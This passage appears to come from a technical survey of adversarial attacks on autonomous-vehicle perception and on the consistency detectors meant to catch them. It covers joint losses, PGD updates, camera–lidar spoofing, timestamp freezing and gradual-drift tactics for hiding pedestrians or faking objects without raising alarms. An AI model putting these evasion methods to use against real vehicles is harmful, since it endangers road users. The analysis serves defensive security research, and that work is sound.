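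Most clean images score below 1, but deleting a pedestrian from both outputs still changes the score very little. An image with 11 boxes, 11 masks and 10 matches scores 20/22 = 0.91, the average for clean images. Deleting a matched pedestrian from both outputs lowers this to 18/20 = 0.90, and no workable threshold would separate the two scores.

In a busy scene, the attacker may need to fool only one of the networks. If the pedestrian disappears only from the object detector's output in the ten-object scene, the score is 18/19 (about 0.95), which is still above the clean average. With two objects in view, the same deletion would lower the score to 0.67, and with one object, to zero. Chen and colleagues tested a printed stop sign that fooled the object detector at 20 and 25 metres while the segmentation network still detected it, and their consistency detector raised an alarm. That result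 may not hold on a street with twenty cars and pedestrians, because the score averages over all of them.

A defender could raise an alarm for any unmatched object instead of averaging, but this would flag many clean images, since the networks disagree about some objects even without an attack. It would also fail to detect a pedestrian missing from both outputs.

The deletion must also leave the other objects alone. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, ran the closest experiment. They attacked an object detector protected by a check that learns which objects normally appear together. The check uses one network's internal features and doesn't compare two outputs. Their attack first fooled the object detector, then found internal features that the check would accept, and finally adjusted the image to produce them. It took only 12 steps with an l∞ budget of 10 on the 256-level scale.

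Yin and colleagues report how often each attack fooled the object detector, and what share of the successful attacks then escaped the check at a 10% false alarm rate. Multiplying the two gives a joint success rate. This rate was 86% for hiding an object on PASCAL VOC, compared with 30% for an attack that ignored the check. It was 80% for changing an object's label and 66% for adding a false object.

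They suggest that hiding works well because a missing object rarely makes the rest of the scene look odd. But in their own baseline, 70% of the objects hidden without regard to the check still triggered an alarm, probably because the perturbation also disturbed the features of other objects. They also found that joint success tended to fall as the number of objects grew, which could make busy streets harder to attack.

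Chen and colleagues' check tolerates some side effects. With a threshold of 0.75, which already flags some clean images, two networks that each report ten objects can disagree about two of them without raising an alarm. An attacker could also include the other objects' clean outputs in the target, so that the search corrects any side effects.

Work on physical attacks suggests that an attack can delete one object from two kinds of output. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) remove the boxes of the people wearing them from an object detector's output. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a vehicle camouflage that can deceive object detection and semantic segmentation together. They had no consistency detector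 to evade, and they changed the vehicle's whole surface with no limit on how visible the pattern could be, so their result doesn't show that a faint perturbation can attack both tasks.

Liu and colleagues also have a loss that would suit a deletion attack better than cosine similarity. It penalises every proposal that overlaps the true box by more than 0.3, whatever its label, using

( log Σᵢ exp(Sᵢ) )²

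where Sᵢ is the confidence of proposal i. If three proposals have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they get 37%, 33% and 30% of the gradient's weight. The attacker therefore pushes all three down together, which avoids the problem with box suppression described earlier.

They also found that an equal-weight sum over several networks lets conflicting gradients cancel. To prevent this, they split the camouflage into small patches, rescaled and realigned the networks' gradients within each patch, and gave more weight to the networks that were harder to fool. This method is an alternative to the single fixed β, but they designed it for a painted surface and didn't test it on a perturbation spread over a whole image.

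## Attacking checks that compare sensors or successive frames

The checks on edges, boxes and masks compare outputs that all come from one camera image, so one perturbation can affect all of them. A check between a camera and a lidar also uses laser measurements, which don't change when the attacker alters pixels. An attacker who wants both outputs to be wrong therefore needs a second perturbation and a way to deliver it. To beat a check between successive frames, the attacker has to maintain a false scene across frames and make it move as a real one would.

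How much protection this gives depends mainly on how many of the compared inputs the attacker controls.

### A joint loss for a camera and a lidar

Suppose one network turns the camera image x_C into an output z_C, and another turns the lidar scan x_L into an output z_L. The attacker adds δ_C to the image and δ_L to the scan, and maximises

J(δ_C, δ_L) = L_C(x_C + δ_C) + L_L(x_L + δ_L) − λ · D(z_C, z_L)

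subject to ‖δ_C‖ ≤ ε_C and ‖δ_L‖ ≤ ε_L

L_C and L_L are the errors of the two networks, D measures how much their outputs disagree, and λ has the same role as in the joint loss for a single image. Each input has its own budget because the units differ. ε_C limits the change in colour values, while ε_L might limit how many centimetres a lidar point can move or how many points the attacker can add.

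For D, the attacker can borrow a formula that Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest for comparing a camera with a radar:

D = |d_C − d_L| / (σ_C + σ_L + c)

Here d_C and d_L are the distances that the two sensors give for the same spot, σ_C and σ_L are their uncertainties, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Averaging over many spots gives a smooth quantity that the attacker can optimise directly.

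Each step of PGD then updates the two perturbations separately:

δ_C ← Π_C( δ_C + α_C · sign(∇J with respect to δ_C) )

δ_L ← Π_L( δ_L + α_L · sign(∇J with respect to δ_L) )

The camera's error doesn't depend on the lidar perturbation δ_L, and the lidar's error doesn't depend on the camera perturbation δ_C, so the attacker can use each sensor's full perturbation budget to raise its error. When two heads share an image, the change to a pixel that raises one head's error may lower the other's. An attacker who controls both sensors avoids this conflict, so raising both errors is in this respect easier than attacking two heads with one perturbation. Only the disagreement term D links the two perturbations.

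Even that link disappears if the attacker pushes both outputs towards the same false scene, as with several heads. The attacker can then run an ordinary targeted attack on each sensor, without any λ. However, the two attacks have to succeed together. If each works 80% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both work only 64% of the time.

The lidar budget may also be a bigger obstacle than the camera budget. A lidar measures distance directly, so moving its points by a few centimetres can't make a truck 20 metres away look 40 metres away. The attack can succeed only if the network misinterprets the slightly altered points. A check that also searches the raw points for objects on stretches of road where both networks detect nothing would still find the truck. The attacker would have to remove points to get past it.

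Many cars combine the sensors' data in one fusion network, so both perturbations affect the final output. A single term, L(f(x_C + δ_C, x_L + δ_L)), then replaces the two error terms, and D compares the features the network extracts from each sensor before merging them.

### What one untouched sensor guarantees

If the attacker can't touch the lidar, then ε_L = 0 and the lidar output stays at its clean value. The disagreement D is now smallest when the camera output matches the lidar's correct one, so the agreement term pulls the camera back towards the truth. The triangle inequality limits how wrong the camera can be without an alarm. If d is the true distance,

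|d_C − d| ≤ |d_C − d_L| + |d_L − d|

Suppose the consistency detector raises an alarm when the camera and lidar distances differ by more than 2 metres, and the lidar is accurate to 0.1 metres. Any camera error above 2.1 metres then triggers an alarm, however the attacker perturbs the camera image. A camera-only check cannot guarantee such a limit, because the attacker can manipulate all of its inputs.

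The limit depends on the alarm threshold. If the alarm is set at D > 3 and the uncertainties are 2 metres for the camera and 0.1 metres for the lidar, the formula above allows the two distances to differ by up to 6.3 metres without raising an alarm. If a network estimates the camera's uncertainty from the attacked image, the attacker can try to raise that too. A camera uncertainty of 10 metres would increase the allowed difference to 30.3 metres. Zhou and colleagues would also give an uncertain camera less weight in the fused result, which would reduce the attacker's gain.

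The guarantee also covers only what both sensors measure. For example, a sticker can change the label of a road sign without changing its lidar points.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) studies this setting for fusion models in general, with an attacker who perturbs one input in the most damaging way and leaves the rest clean. Standard fusion models were "surprisingly vulnerable" across several benchmarks, so having other clean inputs was not enough to protect them. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, found the same vulnerability in a driving simulator, where they attacked only the cameras of two driving systems that also use other sensors. Blurring every frame cut one system's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and the other's from 74 to 1.5, though they tested this on only one route of about a kilometre.

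Fusion models can even discard correct sensor data. Zhou and colleagues perturbed the camera or the radar in five camera–radar systems and found that camera perturbations did severe damage, while radar perturbations did much less. They trace this to designs that rely heavily on the camera and often filter out radar points that conflict with it, which removes correct points when the camera is attacked.

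A fusion model is therefore no substitute for a consistency detector. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, likewise concludes that an uncompromised sensor helps only if the system explicitly checks for disagreement. Zhou and colleagues propose such a check for camera and radar, along with rules for shifting weight to the more reliable sensor, but they leave implementing and testing these design ideas to later work. They also do not attack both sensors at once, so their study provides no evidence about an informed attacker.

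### When more than one source is corrupted

A consistency check needs more sensors if an attacker can corrupt more than one. Suppose n sensors accurately measure the same quantity and an attacker controls t of them. Detecting a false value requires at least one untouched sensor to conflict with it, so n ≥ t + 1. Working out which sensors to trust requires a majority of untouched sensors, so n ≥ 2t + 1.

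Comparing a camera with a radar can reveal that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Zhou and colleagues suggest settling the disagreement with a prediction based on earlier frames. This works only if the attack began recently, because a longer attack will also have corrupted the frames used for the prediction.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* builds its defence on "odd-one-out" learning, which trains a network to spot the source that doesn't fit with the others. That is sensible when only one source is corrupted. But if an attacker controls two of three sensors and makes them agree, the same rule would single out the only correct one. A detector that raises an alarm at any disagreement, without trying to identify the faulty sensor, would still work.

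### Attacks that manufacture agreement

Researchers have shown several ways to corrupt two sensors consistently, though mostly against fusion models. In an early example, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a fusion model, with no separate consistency detector to evade. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, list this work among attacks that use one physical object, such as a 3D-printed one, to fool both sensors. An object's shape determines both which pixels it covers and where the laser pulses land, so changing the shape changes both inputs together. The attacker therefore again has one perturbation that reaches every output.

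Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced the frustum attack, which Khan and colleagues describe as keeping the camera and lidar data semantically consistent. A box in a camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance, so it corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, the frustum, that widens away from the camera. Fake lidar points anywhere in that region project into the same box, so an attacker can place a fake car in front of a real one and have it line up with the real car's image. The study again concerned fusion models.

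The frustum attack also shows that an untouched sensor doesn't guarantee detection. Even with clean camera data, a check that only tests whether the camera and lidar boxes overlap in the image will find agreement. Comparing distances would work better. If the real car is 30 metres away and the fake one 10 metres away, a camera-based distance estimate would differ from the lidar's by about 20 metres.

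Khan and Hasan altered both sensors' data to create a single false object. They used 400 road scenes from KITTI, half for a false car and half for a false pedestrian, and worked as follows:

1. Pick a plausible spot 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car.
2. Add a cluster of lidar points for the object at that spot, based on a library of cars and pedestrians taken from other scenes.
3. Calculate which pixels that spot corresponds to and paste a matching image patch there.
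4. Run a pretrained object detector on the result and count a success if it reports the right kind of object at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

The attack succeeded in 342 of the 400 scenes (85.5%), with 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. The attacker needs to know how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other but doesn't need the network's weights. Khan and Hasan didn't build the infrared projector and lidar spoofing device they propose, and they name sensor noise, lighting and precise timing as obstacles to using them on a road.

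The 85.5% success rate is weak evidence about consistency detectors, because the system had none and Khan and Hasan didn't optimise the attack against a detector or the network. They also didn't test the lidar points alone. Their perception model was a pipeline built around PointPillars, a network that normally works from lidar points, so the points may account for most of the success and the image patch for very little. The false objects came from a library of real ones, so the figure may mainly reflect how often the network detects ordinary cars and pedestrians at that distance, a baseline they don't report.

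An attacker would also need some precision to pass a real cross-check. With a camera focal length of 700 pixels, a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide at 30 metres is 14 pixels wide in the image. An error of half a degree in the attacker's estimate of the sensors' alignment would shift the fake points by about 6 pixels. The camera and lidar boxes would then overlap by only about 0.4, below a typical matching threshold of 0.5. A car 1.8 metres wide at the same distance would still match, with an overlap of about 0.75.

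Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) optimised attacks on both sensors in *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*. They targeted networks that merge their inputs into a map of the scene seen from above. They report an almost complete success rate whenever they perturbed every kind of input a network used. Perturbations made for one network also did significant damage to another with a very different design, so an attacker may not need the exact weights. But the networks had no consistency detector, so the attack, like an all-heads attack, did not need to make the sensors agree.

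These attacks make it hard to assume that nobody can corrupt two sensors at once. Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies they surveyed attack a single sensor, and they note that the field lacks defences that take agreement between sensors into account.

### AION and attacks on timing

*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, an anonymous conference submission, proposes a learned detector called AION and tests it against attacks on both the camera and the lidar. The attacker falsifies the timestamps of images and lidar scans but leaves their contents unchanged. A car's software typically pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, so a false timestamp makes it merge data from different moments.

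AION's encoder turns images and scans into vectors. The designers trained it so that an image and a scan from the same moment get similar vectors, and the similarity falls as the time between them grows. AION compares every image with every scan in a window of three frames and finds the sequence of pairs that matches best. A low total similarity along that sequence suggests an attack.

The designers tested seven patterns of false timing. The average AUC was about 0.95 when the attacker altered only the camera or only the lidar, and they report 0.92 "on most attacks" when the attacker altered both. The table lists the AUC for each pattern on KITTI and on nuScenes, another driving dataset.

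| Timing pattern | Camera only, KITTI | Both sensors, KITTI | Camera only, nuScenes | Both sensors, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Reversed order | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Short bursts of freezing | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Scheduling delays | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Random earlier frames | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Jitter | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
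| Slow drift | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The 0.92 average covers only the bottom five rows, and it falls to about 0.75 over all seven patterns. When both streams freeze on the same moment, AION usually scores the attacked data as more consistent than clean data, because every image in the window matches every scan. The freeze lasts ten frames by default, or about a second at KITTI's lidar rate. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time.

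AION caught five of the patterns partly because of how the test was set up. For attacks on both sensors, the designers varied the settings between the camera and the lidar to imitate real equipment, for instance by up to 30% for jitter and drift. They list such variations for those five patterns but none for freezing or reversal. An informed attacker would use the same timing for both sensors. Nobody optimised any of these fixed patterns against AION, but freezing and reversal, which happened to keep the sensors in step, still defeated it.

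The AION paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests adding other data, such as measurements of the car's own motion. A frozen scene would then conflict with a moving car. However, the paper assumes an attacker who is already inside the vehicle's network and can read and write sensor messages. Such an attacker may be able to delay the motion data as well, and adding sources helps only if there is at least one the attacker can't tamper with.

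### AD² and attacks it had seen before

AD², the detector of Sahu and colleagues, compares images from three cameras with overlapping views and from two successive moments. It is a small network that classifies each input as clean or as one of three attacks. One attack blurs the images, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds coloured stripes, as electromagnetic interference can. The last adds a faint perturbation, limited to 4 or 8 colour levels in the driving tests, that makes an object detector report objects that aren't there.

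AD² made no mistakes on 4,450 test inputs from the CARLA driving simulator. The test used the same three attacks as training and changed only the driving route, so the result doesn't show how AD² would handle a different attack. It is also unclear how much comparing cameras and frames contributed, because CyberDet, an earlier detector designed for single-image classification, reached 98% accuracy on the same test. Each attack leaves traces that a network could learn to recognise in a single image.

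Sahu and colleagues say that their attackers didn't know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This is reasonable for the blur and the stripes but doesn't apply to the faint perturbation, which the attacker adds to the digital image. AD² is an ordinary neural network with a usable gradient, so an attacker with its weights could add its "clean" score to the loss and run PGD. Until someone tries this, the perfect score doesn't show whether AD² can detect an informed attacker.

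### Checking an object's label against its motion

In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) tested an attack optimised against their own detector, PercepGuard. PercepGuard records each object's track, the sequence of boxes around it across video frames. A second network predicts the kind of object from the track alone, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the perception system's label. A person usually has a tall, thin box and moves more slowly than a car, so a car mislabelled as a person should stand out.

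PercepGuard caught up to 99% of attacks using patches that weren't designed to evade it, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. An attacker who knew the detector's weights then designed patches to evade it as well. To pass off a car as a person, for instance, the patch also had to make the bounding boxes tall instead of wide. These patches cut the detection rate to 85.6%.

Man and colleagues then gave PercepGuard the speed of the car carrying the camera and the relative speed of the object. In CARLA, this raised detection of adaptive attacks back to 99%, because a person doesn't keep pace with a fast car, whatever the shape of the bounding box. In real-world tests with patches displayed on a monitor or projected, the detector caught 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive.

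The improvement fits the argument about untouched sensors, because the speeds can come from speed sensors and lidar, which a patch on the back of a car doesn't normally affect. As *When appearance and motion disagree* points out, the basic version of PercepGuard compares a camera label with motion measured by the same camera, so one patch can change both. An attacker who could also alter the speeds would again control everything the check compares. The speeds are also probably less informative in a traffic jam, where cars move about as slowly as people.

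PercepGuard checks only for wrong labels. An object missing from the output has no track to check, so an attack that erases a pedestrian wouldn't raise an alarm. The 99% figure comes from the designers' own adaptive attack, run in a simulator.

The boat study's check compares a label based on the boat's appearance with motion measured by an independent sensor. An attacker who knows about the check has to change how the boat actually moves to evade it. But the patches tested on the boats' hulls only hid the boats from the object detector and never changed their labels, so the study didn't produce the camera attack that its check is meant to expose.

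### Keeping up a false scene over time

A check between frames needs its own version of the joint loss. For frames x₁ to x_T, the attacker maximises

Σₜ L(xₜ + δₜ) − λ · D(z₁, …, z_T)

where zₜ is the output for frame t and D measures how implausibly the outputs change. An attacker who controls a camera controls every frame from the moment the attack starts. The only data out of reach are the frames from before, so the start of the attack is when a check like this has its best chance. A truck that disappears from one frame to the next conflicts with the clean frames just before it, while a truck that the car has never detected conflicts with nothing.

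*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses this idea to detect fake cars in lidar data. Its detector predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and compares the prediction with the perception system's current output. It detected spoofed cars with a 98% success rate. The paper leaves attacks that inject points into consecutive frames to future work, so this rate doesn't cover an attacker who gives the fake car a believable path.

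An attacker can also change the scene gradually. Suppose a check tolerates 0.2 metres of unexplained movement between frames, to allow for ordinary measurement errors, and the car processes ten frames per second. The attacker can then shift the reported position of a vehicle sideways at 2 metres per second without raising an alarm, moving it a full 3.5-metre lane in under two seconds. The movement would resemble a real lane change. A defender could compare positions over longer periods, but real vehicles change lanes too, so a stricter rule would raise more false alarms.

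*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses gradual change to attack drones that follow a person. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that shrinks the drone's bounding box around its target, so the drone flies closer to compensate. To evade consistency checks, they designed the pattern to keep the box's changes consistent over time, and they report that the attack gets past recent checks. The result concerns false distances in drones rather than false labels in cars.
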